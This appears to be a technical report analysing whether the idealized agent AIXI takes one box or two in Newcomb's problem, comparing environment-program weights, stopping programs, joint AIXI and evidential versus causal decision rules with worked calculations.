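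AIXI can model common causes when others play Newcomb's problem. Its programs can include another player's brain, which can explain both the player's choice and the Predictor's prediction. AIXI cannot model its own choice this way, because its action enters every environment program as an input with no cause inside the program, and no environment program can contain the AIXI equation. The true model is therefore missing from AIXI's hypotheses. According to the participant who made this diagnosis, AIXI could reproduce the true model's behaviour only by adding backward causation or magic to its environment.

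The same participant explained how a person can do better. A one-boxer can believe that the million is already in the box because they predictably one-box, and then take only that box, without thinking that reaching for it changes what's inside. AIXI can't reason this way. If it believes that the million is already in the box, it runs a program in which the million is there, feeds in "two boxes", and gets a predicted payoff of $1,001,000.

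Updateless decision theory, which one-boxes, evaluates a whole policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) instead of a single action. According to the earlier discussion, it gives the same output as causal decision theory if the world uses the agent's policy only on inputs that come in a fixed order and never repeat. AIXI's environment programs meet this condition because they receive one action per cycle, and each action follows a longer history than the last. Causal reasoning is therefore good enough in every world that AIXI can represent. Newcomb's problem breaks the condition because the world uses the policy twice in the same situation, once when the Predictor works out what AIXI will do and once when AIXI does it.

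This diagnosis explains why AIXI can't one-box for the right reason, but it doesn't show that AIXI two-boxes. A matching program would lead AIXI to one-box for a wrong reason, and AIXI doesn't distinguish right reasons from wrong ones. Showing that it two-boxes also requires the claim about program lengths.

### A predictor that reasons

A Predictor can often forecast what an agent will do without simulating it, even if the agent is uncomputable, as AIXI is. Trying to simulate AIXI runs into difficulties because AIXI is modelling the Predictor at the same time. But if AIXI knows the rules of chess and wants to win, anyone who plays against it can predict that they will lose, even without knowing any of the moves it will make.

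The two-boxing side used this idea to construct a proof. In the proof, the Predictor has the AIXI equation and searches for a convincing argument about what AIXI will do. AIXI has enough evidence to model the Predictor accurately, and the Predictor knows this. The Predictor finds the following argument.

1. AIXI can model the Predictor, so by the time it chooses it will have concluded that the box is full or that the box is empty.
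2. Whichever it has concluded, two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing.
3. AIXI therefore takes both boxes.
4. The Predictor should leave the box empty, and its forecast will be correct.

The Predictor has no better option. If it filled the box, AIXI would still take both, and the forecast would be wrong.

Step 2 shows that two-boxing scores higher under both beliefs about the box, so the Predictor can work out AIXI's choice without first working out its belief. This keeps the proof from being circular, even though AIXI's belief depends on the forecast, the forecast depends on its choice, and the choice should depend on its belief. Another participant in the discussion worried that the proof was circular but dropped the objection after working through the details.

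AIXI doesn't need to be certain about what the opaque box contains. If only fixed-content programs have weight, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the odds that the box is full, so AIXI still two-boxes when it follows the Predictor's reasoning and revises those odds. This differs from some other decision problems, where a causal agent that keeps revising its beliefs in light of its own plans never settles on an action.

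This Predictor pays a million dollars to an agent whose formula yields "one box", and AIXI misses the million because its own formula yields "two boxes". A critic complained that the Predictor doesn't predict anything and could just leave every box empty and make sure that AIXI knows. But an always-empty box would pay nothing to any one-boxer.

### What the proof assumes

Step 1 assumes that AIXI concludes either that the box is full or that it is empty. This leaves out the programs in which the content depends on the action, so Step 2 takes $a$ and $b$, the shares of the matching and contrary programs, to be zero. AIXI would also two-box if $a-b$ were below 0.001. But whether $a-b$ is that small is the point in dispute, so the proof can't settle it.

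A small change to the weights reverses the result. In the earlier mixture of 99% always-empty and 1% matching programs, AIXI is almost sure that the opaque box is empty but still takes only that box. A Predictor that went through the four steps would wrongly forecast two-boxing. A more careful Predictor would compare the weights first and could then prove that AIXI takes one box, so the method of proof doesn't favor either answer.

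The two-boxing side defended step 1 on the grounds that, in Newcomb's problem, the Predictor has already filled or emptied the box and the agent knows it. If AIXI knows this, they argued, nearly all its weight must be on programs in which the action doesn't affect the box's contents.

But the problem also stipulates a reliable Predictor, and the agent knows this too. A fixed-content program satisfies the stipulation about timing, but its forecast is right for only one of the two actions. The Predictor is wrong about two-boxing if the box is always full, and wrong about one-boxing if it is always empty. A matching program makes the Predictor right about both, but it sets the content only after reading the action. No program that fills the box before reading the action can satisfy both stipulations for both actions. The wording of the problem therefore doesn't determine which programs an informed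 AIXI would favour, so we still have to compare their lengths.

### Whether the agent's model is false

The critics also objected that the belief that the box is full isn't self-consistent. They asked why a universal prior, which is supposed to be good at prediction, should favour a model that AIXI's own next move makes false.

The reply was that it doesn't have to. AIXI can follow the Predictor's argument and conclude that the Predictor foresaw two-boxing and left the box empty. This "always empty" model is self-consistent, so the failure of the "always full" model doesn't count against it. Although no environment program can contain AIXI, one can contain a Predictor who writes out a four-step argument about AIXI and acts on the conclusion.

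This answers the charge that AIXI must believe something false about the box. Critics can still say that the model is wrong about one-boxing, since an always-empty program predicts an empty box even if the agent takes only that box, while a reliable Predictor would have filled it. The defender of two-boxing held that a forecast only has to be right about the decision the agent actually makes. AIXI's percepts can't decide between these views, because an AIXI that always takes both boxes never sees what one-boxing would have paid.

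The reply also gives no independent support to two-boxing. The simulated Predictor concludes that AIXI will two-box only if AIXI's weights lead it to two-box. If matching programs have enough weight to make AIXI one-box, a Predictor who reasons correctly fills the box, and the physics-like programs that simulate this Predictor are then always-full programs. The physics-like programs are right about the content whichever choice the weights produce, so their accuracy is not evidence of what the weights are.

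## The case that action-reading models lead to one-boxing

AIXI will take one box only if programs that fill the box to match its action have at least about a thousandth of the weight. In 2014, the people who expected AIXI to one-box described several such programs and argued that none is as strange as it sounds. Hutter's definition permits these programs, but it's less clear that they are short enough to get that much weight.

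### Filling the box after the action arrives

The most direct construction is a program that reads the action $a_k$ from its input tape. The program simulates the world up to the point where the Predictor either puts the money in the box or doesn't, then moves the Predictor's hand according to $a_k$. The construction's defender compared this hand to the robot's own arm. The program passes the action through a motor controller to the arm, and it can pass the action through the Predictor to the box in the same way. If AIXI saw two robot arms that both moved according to its output, it would have no reason to treat one as its own and the other's movement as a coincidence. On this view, we object to the action controlling the Predictor's hand only because we're used to having one body.

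The Predictor filled the box yesterday, and AIXI has received percepts since then. In Hutter's definition, the program must print yesterday's percepts before it can read today's action, whereas the defender said that the whole list of actions is on the tape from the big bang onwards.

The program can get around this by restarting its simulated world in every cycle (nobody in the discussion made this point). Each time, it puts in all the actions so far, runs forward to the present and prints only the newest percept. Yesterday's percepts came from a run in which $a_k$ was still blank. When $a_k$ arrives, the program simulates yesterday again, this time with the Predictor reading $a_k$. The Predictor may behave differently in the new run, but AIXI's record stays the same because the program has already printed those percepts. So the program doesn't need special code to stop the Predictor's face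 from giving the answer away. The two-boxing side had counted the need for such code as a disadvantage. The program does need a default value for the blank, and the run with that default has to reproduce what AIXI actually saw.

Another participant proposed leaving the box's content undetermined until the action arrives. Programmers call this a thunk, a stored set of instructions that the program follows only when it needs the result. Here the simulated Predictor closes a box whose content is "whatever matches $a_k$". No percept before the choice depends on the content, so the program doesn't have to work it out until it has the action and must produce the payoff. Money never appears or vanishes in this program, because the program contains no fact about the money before then. The participant conceded that it may be a matter of definition whether an agent with such a model believes what Newcomb's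 problem requires it to believe.

Thunks work best in a coarse model. In a detailed physical simulation, a million dollars in banknotes presses on the table and changes the sound the box makes when the Predictor sets it down. If any of this affects a percept before the choice, even slightly, the program can't compute that percept until it reads the action that determines the box's contents. AIXI won't send the action until it has the percept, so the program stalls and AIXI discards it.

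The same participant also proposed a program that searches for proofs. It contains axioms about the physical world outside AIXI's machine, and adds AIXI's actions so far as axioms about the signals on the robot's control wires. It then looks for a proof that AIXI's input wire carries a 1 at a given time, or a proof that it carries a 0, and prints whichever it finds first. Proofs don't have to follow the order of events, so an axiom about today's signal can help to prove something about yesterday's box. Suppose the axioms include these two:

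- The Predictor fills the box exactly when it forecasts one-boxing.
- The forecast is the same as the signal on the robot's control wire.

The program can prove that the box is full if we add "the wire carries *one box*", and that it is empty if we add "the wire carries *two boxes*". Without the second axiom it can prove neither, unless it can derive the forecast from other axioms about how the Predictor studies the robot. In that case the content is the same for both actions, so this is another fixed-content program. The proof search therefore lets the action determine the content only if the program includes something like the second axiom, which takes bits to write. The two-boxing side replied similarly that the axioms AIXI learns would resemble physics and wouldn't include a rule that the Predictor is right.

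The axioms also have to leave out AIXI's machine. If they implied that the robot will take both boxes, adding "the wire carries *one box*" would make them contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the program might print either bit.

### Whether the Predictor has to be a magician

Critics objected that action-reading models don't involve prediction. They argued that if the action determines what is in the opaque box, the Predictor is a fake or a magician, and the problem reduces to whether a million dollars is more than a thousand.

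The participant who had proposed reading the tape answered with an argument from determinism. He had gone to the store that day. If the world is deterministic, its initial state already settled that he would go, and a world with the same laws in which he stayed home must have started differently. Someone who could read the initial state could have forecast the trip without the trip influencing the forecast backwards in time.

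When AIXI compares one-boxing with two-boxing, it compares two worlds of this kind. Writing a different action on the tape is a crude way to give them different initial states, and a Predictor that looks up the action stands in for one that examines the initial state. The participant called the action tape a clever hack because it means AIXI doesn't have to model itself. He thought the resulting picture was ugly but wrong only "up to a constant", meaning a fixed number of extra bits.

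He also claimed that AIXI uses a different machine to evaluate each action, because the tapes differ. His opponent replied that the machine and the programs are the same and only the input changes. The opponent is right, and this limits the argument from determinism. A fixed-content program gives both worlds the same past and makes them differ only at the robot's wire. A determinist can call that false, since something must have caused the signal, but AIXI can't reject the program for that reason, because the program agrees with every percept.

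The two-boxing side also objected that if the action is part of the initial state of the world, AIXI should be able to find it there before acting, perhaps by examining its own robot. The chronological condition forbids that, so the action has to be visible to the Predictor but hidden from AIXI, which seems arbitrary.

The one-boxing side again appealed to the opaque box, and said that any way of learning its content in advance would amount to watching a video of the Predictor filling it. The two-boxing side objected that an agent can work out what is in an opaque box without seeing inside. They gave the example of a person who reliably takes one box, who is already confident that the money is there even though the box is opaque.

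That distinction is correct, but it barely weakens the case for the matching programs. Under a matching program, AIXI can work out in advance only that the content will agree with its choice, not which choice it will make. The objection is stronger for other traces of the action, such as the Predictor's notes or tone of voice, though the program that starts again each cycle avoids those.

The argument from determinism shows that a matching program can be a reasonable, if clumsy, model of a real Predictor, but not that AIXI gives this model enough weight. With the usual payoffs, enough weight requires a constant below about 10 bits.

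### What the link costs

The participant who guessed that the link would take under a hundred bits considered this small because a camera delivers far more than that in a fraction of a second. But percepts offset a penalty only if they rule out the shorter competing programs. Without such evidence, a penalty near a hundred bits would make the chance of a matching program worth practically nothing.

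In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the comparison of the two priors, made a point that could lower the figure. He was answering the worry that AIXI would come to see its actions as the output of a physical computer and conclude that its choices make no difference. Wyeth replied that AIXI's models are given its actions as input and don't have to predict them. As long as the robot's movements match AIXI's record of its actions, that input explains the movements perfectly, and any physical explanation of where they come from would be longer. If someone tampers with the robot and its movements no longer match the record, AIXI can learn that too.

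Wyeth doesn't apply this idea to the Predictor, and in the same discussion he treats AIXI's decision theory as causal. But the idea suggests a short matching program. Every program that correctly predicts the robot's movements already has code that reads the action, so a matching program might reuse that code for the forecast.

Reusing the code avoids specifying the action twice, but the program must still specify where else the action goes. The following rough estimate is again this report's own arithmetic. Suppose the program has separate routines for the robot, the Predictor and the boxes, with 64 places where a programmer could substitute one value for another and 8 values to choose from. Choosing the place takes 6 bits and choosing the value takes 3, so the link takes 9 bits. If nothing else distinguishes the families, AIXI then one-boxes. With 128 places and 16 values, the link takes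 11 bits and AIXI two-boxes.

A program that simulates particles has to locate the forecast somewhere in the simulated world, because it has no routine called "Predictor". Even starting from the robot's position, picking out one cubic centimetre in a room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres means choosing among 75 million, which takes about 26 bits. The program must also specify a time and a way to turn the action into a forecast. The 26 bits alone make the chance of a million dollars worth less than two cents. Locating the robot's control wire also takes many bits, but all the programs that model the robot need them, so they don't affect the odds between those programs.

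The penalty depends heavily on how the surviving programs describe the world. I expect it to be well over 10 bits if they describe particles, and possibly under 10 if they describe people and boxes. An experienced AIXI has seen a great deal that only detailed physics explains, which favours two-boxing, though a universal machine with a short instruction for "the forecast" would reverse this.

A program might avoid the second address by replacing the robot's address with a general rule, such as "wherever something works out what the AIXI equation outputs, use $a_k$". This rule would cover both the arm and the forecast. It builds on the tape-reading participant's remark that AIXI has no preference for the copy of its equation in the robot over the copy that the Predictor is studying. But the program would have to recognise reasoning about an equation among simulated particles, and nobody has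 shown that this takes fewer bits than specifying a wire's location.

Another argument for one-boxing relies on AIXI's programs including simulations of every human mind and of much cleverer computable minds. According to this argument, good forecasters should gain weight as AIXI gains experience, so if people can understand Newcomb's problem, AIXI can too. With the action as input, a program could show a simulated person the history and the action, then print what the person expects to happen next. The person expects a full box when told "one box" and an empty one when told "two boxes", so the program is a matching program. But a person who thinks of the action as an outside intervention would give the same answer both times. The program also has to contain the person, or else simulate a world and find the person in it, which again requires an address.

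### Programs that stop on a mismatch

One participant on the one-boxing side proposed a program that does not change the past. It simulates an ordinary Predictor who forecasts one-boxing and fills the box. When the action arrives, the program prints the payoff if the action matches the forecast, and otherwise loops forever without printing another percept. We can call this a stopping-full program. A stopping-empty program does the same with a forecast of two-boxing and an empty box.

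(He also suggested a program that splits its simulation in two when the Predictor prepares the box, runs both branches, and drops the wrong one when the action arrives. That program always has a payoff to print, so it is an ordinary matching program.)

AIXI can and must consider programs that loop forever, although his opponent doubted that it could. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) explain in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this limit, the halting problem, rules out a suitable universal prior whose probabilities always sum to 1. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore sum to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that gets no more percepts can take no more actions. They also prove that an agent maximising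 expected reward treats the missing probability exactly like the probability of entering a permanent state in which every reward is zero.

The same thing happens in AIXI's equation. A program that stops outputting percepts after the action "two boxes" never produces all the percepts of a lifetime that includes this action, so it adds nothing to the value of two-boxing.

| Program | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing |
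|---|---|---|
| Always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Stopping-full | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Stopping-empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The check makes no difference when the box is empty, because one-boxing earns nothing there anyway. When the box is full, it turns a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing into a $1,000,000 advantage for one-boxing. If stopping-full programs have a share $g$ of the weight and matching and contrary programs have none, AIXI one-boxes when

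$$Mg>K(1-g),\qquad\text{or}\qquad g>\frac{K}{M+K}=\frac{1}{1{,}001}.$$

This allows a penalty of up to $\log_2 1000\approx 9.97$ bits, practically the same as for matching programs.

We could also leave silent programs out of the average by dividing the total reward for each action by the weight of the programs that still respond to that action. The two methods can lead to different choices. (Hutter leaves a different division out of his equation, one whose divisor is the same for both actions.)

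| Shares of the weight | Silence counts as zero: one box / two boxes | Renormalised: one box / two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping-full 0.5, stopping-empty 0.5 | $500,000 / $500 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
| Stopping-full 0.0001, stopping-empty 0.9999 | $100 / $999.90 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
| Stopping-full and stopping-empty 0.00005 each, always full and always empty 0.49995 each | $500,000 / $500,949.95 | $500,025 / $500,975 |

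In the second row, renormalising makes AIXI behave like an evidential agent. When it considers one-boxing, only the stopping-full programs respond, so it becomes certain that the box is full, even though it had given that a probability of one in ten thousand. Under the standard equation, considering an action never changes AIXI's beliefs. Even with renormalising, AIXI one-boxes only if the action-reading programs have enough weight. In the last row, ordinary fixed-content programs hold nearly all of the weight, and AIXI two-boxes under both methods.

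Hutter's AIXI assigns zero reward once a program stops producing output. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the probability missing because of such programs has to represent the agent's death. They consider it equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next, and they calculate expected utilities with a method from imprecise probability theory. The standard value function is a special case of this method, so an agent can score these programs the usual way without believing it might die.

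Because silence scores zero, adding a constant to every reward can change which boxes AIXI takes, although such a shift normally doesn't affect an agent's choices. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are nonnegative and seeks it if they are negative. In Newcomb's problem, with 99% of the weight on always-full programs and 1% on stopping-full ones, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $990,990, so AIXI takes one box. If we subtract $1,001,001 from every reward, all the rewards become negative and silence becomes the best outcome. One-boxing is then worth −$1,001 and two-boxing −$0.99, so AIXI takes both boxes.

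The effect is larger if the choice isn't the last of AIXI's lifetime, because a program that stops also cancels all later rewards. Suppose AIXI expects another billion dollars afterwards, and that stopping-full programs have a share of 0.0002, stopping-empty programs 0.0001 and fixed-content programs the rest. One-boxing then has an expected reward about $99,200 higher than two-boxing, although AIXI would two-box with these shares if the choice were its last. If the two small shares are swapped, two-boxing is ahead by about $100,900. When later rewards are this large, AIXI makes whichever choice it thinks the Predictor is more likely to have forecast.

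All of this depends on stopping programs having enough weight, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do. First, a reversed check that stops when forecast and action agree is about as short as the original, so at first the two nearly cancel, as matching and contrary programs do. Earlier rounds with the Predictor can rule out the reversed check. Second, the original also competes with the same program without any check. A round in which forecast and action agree rules out neither, and a round in which they disagree rules out only the program with the check. The participant who proposed the check thought that a constant amount of evidence would be enough to select it, but no amount can favor it over the unchecked program.

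The evidence can favour matching programs instead. Martin and colleagues prove that, as AIXI survives, its belief in a dangerous environment can't grow relative to its belief in the renormalised version of that environment. For example, a bundle of stopping programs might have half its weight forecasting each action in every round. Renormalising the bundle gives a hypothesis in which the content always matches the action, and each round that AIXI survives halves the bundle's weight relative to that hypothesis.

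### The transparent box

All three constructions fail when the box is transparent, because the program must output the visible content before AIXI acts and so can't set it by reading the action. A thunk can't be left unevaluated until the action arrives, and a proof search has to derive what AIXI sees from earlier actions alone. The program that starts again each cycle could only make the visible million vanish when AIXI reaches for the second box. Experience with ordinary money rules out the programs in which money routinely vanishes like this, leaving only those that make a special exception for this case.

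Stopping programs remain possible. If AIXI sees an empty box, one-boxing earns nothing under both always-empty and stopping-empty programs, so it takes both boxes for the $1,000. If it sees a full box, only always-full and stopping-full programs remain, and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $(1-g)\cdot\$1{,}001{,}000$, where $g$ is now the stopping-full share of the remaining weight. With $g=0.01$ this is $990,990, so AIXI one-boxes. With $g=0.0001$ it is $1,000,899.90, so AIXI takes both boxes. AIXI again one-boxes only when $g$ is above 1 in 1,001.

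Renormalising helped one-boxing when the box was opaque, but it rules out one-boxing here. The programs that still respond to "two boxes" all contain a full box, so two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 however large $g$ is. An evidential agent that has looked into the box reasons the same way.

A program with the reversed check cancels the effect of the program with the check, which also can't gain weight relative to the same program without the check. AIXI therefore most likely takes both boxes when it can see what's in them, and a reliable Predictor would leave the large-prize box empty. If stopping-full programs did have enough weight, AIXI would take one box and never find out whether taking the second was dangerous. Martin and colleagues similarly describe an AIXI at the edge of a cliff that never jumps, so it never gets evidence about whether the fall would kill it.

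## The case for one-boxing when the prior also predicts actions

One participant in the 2014 discussion assumed that the agent's programs output its actions along with its percepts, as they do under the joint prior. One-boxing then looks almost unavoidable, because the agent can treat its own action as evidence of the Predictor's forecast.

### Sorting programs by what they print

Suppose the agent has heard the rules, the opaque box is closed, and only the choice remains. Every program consistent with the history so far next prints an action, the content of the box and a reward. The participant sorted the programs by what they print at this step.

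| Class | Next action | Opaque box | Reward | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One box | Full | $1,000,000 | Right |
| 2 | Two boxes | Empty | $1,000 | Right |
| 3 | One box | Empty | $0 | Wrong |
| 4 | Two boxes | Full | $1,001,000 | Wrong |

A fifth class covers everything else (his example was a pink elephant appearing), and an agent that knows some physics should give it almost no weight. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the total weights of the four classes in the table. To value one-boxing, the agent keeps only the programs that print "one box" and averages their rewards. It values two-boxing in the same way:

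$$V(\text{one box})=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,p_1}{p_1+p_3},\qquad V(\text{two boxes})=\frac{1{,}000\,p_2+1{,}001{,}000\,p_4}{p_2+p_4}.$$

Classes 1 and 2 fit the description of Newcomb's problem, but classes 3 and 4 don't. The participant argued that if the agent has "enough evidence" that it faces the problem, then by definition $p_1$ is much larger than $p_3$ and $p_2$ is much larger than $p_4$. One-boxing is then worth nearly $1,000,000 and two-boxing little more than $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

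He didn't think this required strange physics, because a program could contain a physical variable that determines the agent's next action, and the Predictor could observe it. A program that prints the action can also contain the mechanism that produces it, or at least a rough copy, which the Predictor can study the day before. The forecast and the choice then share a common cause, which AIXI's programs can't represent, and the program doesn't need an exception that lets the Predictor read the action tape.

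### What Hutter's definition does with actions

The participant's opponent replied that AIXI's programs take actions as input. The participant traced Hutter's equation back to Solomonoff's, which gets a joint probability from programs without input and then divides it by a marginal probability. He later conceded the point about inputs but didn't think it affected the rest of his argument.

Hutter does keep Solomonoff's rule of dividing one probability by another, but he changes what goes into it. His notation underlines whatever a distribution predicts and leaves conditions plain, and he never underlines an action. In the notation used here, the probability of the next percept is

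$$\frac{\xi^{AI}(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})}{\xi^{AI}(e_{1:k-1}\,\|\,a_{1:k-1})}.$$

The divisor doesn't contain the current action $a_k$. The participant's formulas divide by $p_1+p_3$ and $p_2+p_4$, the probabilities of the two actions.

Suppose the agent's programs give one-boxing a probability of 1% and the Predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, so that $p_1=0.0099$, $p_3=0.0001$, $p_2=0.9801$ and $p_4=0.0099$. The participant's formulas give $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as for an evidential agent. To use these programs in AIXI, we can turn each one into a stopping program that checks whether the agent's action matches the one it would have printed. If the actions differ, the program gives no output, which AIXI counts as zero. AIXI therefore values one-boxing at $9,900 and two-boxing at $10,890, and takes both boxes.

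The participant had therefore described a different agent, though one with a precedent in Hutter's work. In their comparison of the two priors, Wyeth and Hutter mention an alternative prior from Hutter's 2005 book that can be viewed as an attempt to update in advance on the actions the agent intends to take. They add that this prior doesn't satisfy the chronological condition, citing their own unpublished result.

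### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter make the participant's agent precise as joint AIXI, which uses the joint prior $\xi_U$ and plans as AIXI does. They call this the most direct way to turn AIXI into an agent that is part of its world, and say that people usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ the action under consideration. Joint AIXI expects the percept $e$ with probability

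$$\xi_U(e\mid h\,a)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a\,e)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}=\sum_i w_i(h\,a)\;\nu_i(e\mid h\,a),\qquad w_i(h\,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}.$$

Each $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and $w_i$ is its prior weight. (The paper's printed formula for $w_i(h\,a)$ omits the factor $w_i$.) The term $\nu_i(h\,a)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the history $h$, multiplied by the probability that it gives to the action $a$ given that history. A hypothesis that gives the action a high probability therefore gains weight when the agent merely considers taking it.

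For example, joint AIXI might give equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, the box is full and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.9. In the second, the box is empty and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.1. When joint AIXI considers one-boxing, the first hypothesis's weight rises to 0.9, so one-boxing is worth $900,000. When it considers two-boxing, that weight falls to 0.1, so two-boxing is worth $101,000. Joint AIXI therefore one-boxes, even though the box's content doesn't depend on the action in either hypothesis. AIXI would keep both weights at 0.5 and two-box, because it would value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000.

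Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory, because hypotheses that favour an action sequence get more weight when the agent evaluates that sequence. They consider it somewhat short-sighted because joint AIXI plans ahead but predicts the next percept by conditioning only on its actions so far, not on those it intends to take later.

The evidential behaviour depends on the prior linking the agent to the environment. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a narrower prior in which every hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment, and a pair's weight is the policy's weight times the environment's. Considering an action then changes the weights of the policies but not those of the environments. They show that this prior's percept predictions match AIXI's up to a constant factor. In Newcomb's problem, a universal prior of this kind again leaves out the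 common cause, because it treats the agent's policy as independent of what the Predictor has done.

A third construction lies between AIXI and joint AIXI. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment, using the hypothesis's predictions given each action, before averaging the environments. A hypothesis gains weight for predicting past percepts well, but not for predicting actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's prior or joint AIXI's predictions do. Wyeth and Hutter remark that it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory, but updates those weights by causal standards.

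They don't apply this mixture to Newcomb's problem, but the two hypotheses from the example show what would happen. On their own, these hypotheses lead to two-boxing, because their weights no longer change with the action. But the mixture also contains a third hypothesis, in which a coin toss decides which of the first two is true. Under this hypothesis, the box is full with probability 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. If the third hypothesis has share $s$ of the mixture, the agent one-boxes when $0.8s>0.001$, so any share above 0.125% is enough. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether the action and the box's content are correlated within a single hypothesis or only across separate ones.

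### Evidence from an action, from a policy, or from neither

Everitt and colleagues had already studied agents of this sort in 2015, but they gave the agent an accurate model $\mu$ instead of having it learn one. They found two ways to extend evidential decision theory to a sequence of choices, and one way to extend causal decision theory. The three rules differ in what the agent uses as evidence about the hidden state $s$, which in Newcomb's problem is the content of the box.

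| Rule | Belief about the hidden state | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h\,a)$ | The history and the next action |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h,\pi)$ | The history and everything the agent would do until the end of its lifetime |
| Causal | $\mu(s\mid h)$ | The history alone |

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy from now on, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The causal rule has only one version because an intervention provides no evidence, so intervening on the whole policy leads to the same prediction as intervening on the next action. All three agents treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state, unlike AIXI, whose programs are not weighted by how well they predict its past actions.

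In the ordinary problem, both evidential agents take one box and the causal agent takes two. Everitt and colleagues then add a first step in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The Predictor makes its forecast after this step and takes the contract into account. With an error rate of 1%, the agents value their options as follows.

| Policy | Both evidential rules | Causal rule |
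|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then one-box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, then two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal agent signs because the contract can still influence the forecast, and then one-boxes because the fine makes two-boxing worse. It would pay up to $499,000 for the contract. The evidential agents expect to one-box anyway and would pay at most $10,000, their expected loss from the remaining 1% chance of an error. If the forecast came before the contract, the causal agent wouldn't sign either.

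The two evidential rules differ when the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing, though they lead to the same behaviour.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

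Before it looks, the policy-evidential agent values looking and then one-boxing as highly as one-boxing without looking, because the plan to one-box is evidence of a full box. But it can't rely on that plan, because it would two-box after looking, as the action-evidential agent would. It values looking and then two-boxing at $11,000, so it doesn't look. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it takes both boxes either way.

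Joint AIXI conditions in the same way as the action-evidential agent, so the same limits should apply to it. It can one-box when the box is opaque, but it takes both boxes once it has seen the contents (leaving aside hypotheses in which money vanishes).

Treating actions as evidence can also lead to worse choices in other problems. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and petting it is pleasant and harmless but more common among the infected. The evidential agent values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten, although this has no effect on whether it is infected. The causal agent values them at −4 and −5 and pets the kitten. In a longer version, the agent may first pay a doctor to remove the parasite. The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent reasons that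 it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it isn't infected, and doesn't go.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers end up with. By that standard, the causal rule fails in Newcomb's problem and the evidential rules fail in the parasite problem, so they accept neither as the final answer. A designer who chose the joint prior to make AIXI one-box would risk the same failure as the evidential rules.

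### When one-boxing is itself improbable

An agent can't condition on an action that its model gives zero probability. Everitt and colleagues therefore require every action to have some probability, which is why the Predictor in their examples always has a positive error rate. The joint universal prior meets this requirement because every action is printed by some program. But the probability can be extremely small, and then what the agent expects from the action depends on whichever hypotheses happen to allow for it.

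The next calculation doesn't come from the literature. Suppose joint AIXI has narrowed the world down to two programs with access to random bits.

- In program C the Predictor is always right, and the agent one-boxes with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.
- In program D the box is always empty, and the agent chooses at random, with probability ½ for each action.

A probability like $2^{-20}$ is plausible. If the agent has always two-boxed, a program that prints "two boxes" in every cycle except one has to specify that cycle, and picking one cycle out of a million takes about 20 bits.

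Let $R$ be the weight of C divided by the weight of D before the agent considers its action. Given one-boxing, C keeps $2^{-20}$ of its weight and D keeps half, so

$$V(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\cdot\frac{2^{-20}R}{2^{-20}R+\tfrac12}=1{,}000{,}000\cdot\frac{R}{R+2^{19}}.$$

Two-boxing is worth $1,000, because the two-boxer finds an empty box in both programs. One-boxing therefore wins when

$$R>\frac{2^{19}}{999}\approx 525,$$

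which means that C needs about 9 bits more posterior weight than D.

| Advantage of C over D | Share of C | Value of one-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% | $1.91 | Two boxes |
| 5 bits | 97.0% | $61.03 | Two boxes |
| 9 bits | 99.8% | $975.61 | Two boxes |
| 10 bits | 99.9% | $1,949.32 | One box |

With a 9-bit advantage, the agent is 99.8% sure that the Predictor never errs, but it still takes both boxes. When it imagines taking only one box, it concludes that it must be choosing at random, in which case the opaque box is empty.

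The appeal to "enough evidence" fails here because evidence that the Predictor is reliable raises the combined weight of classes 1 and 2, and that weight can belong almost entirely to class 2. In the 9-bit row, the two classes hold about 99.9% of the weight, nearly all of it in class 2, and $p_1$ is only about a thousandth of $p_3$. The participant could answer that this agent doesn't yet have enough evidence in his sense. But then "enough evidence" has to include evidence about what happens to one-boxers in particular, and nothing in the argument shows why an agent that has always two-boxed should have it.

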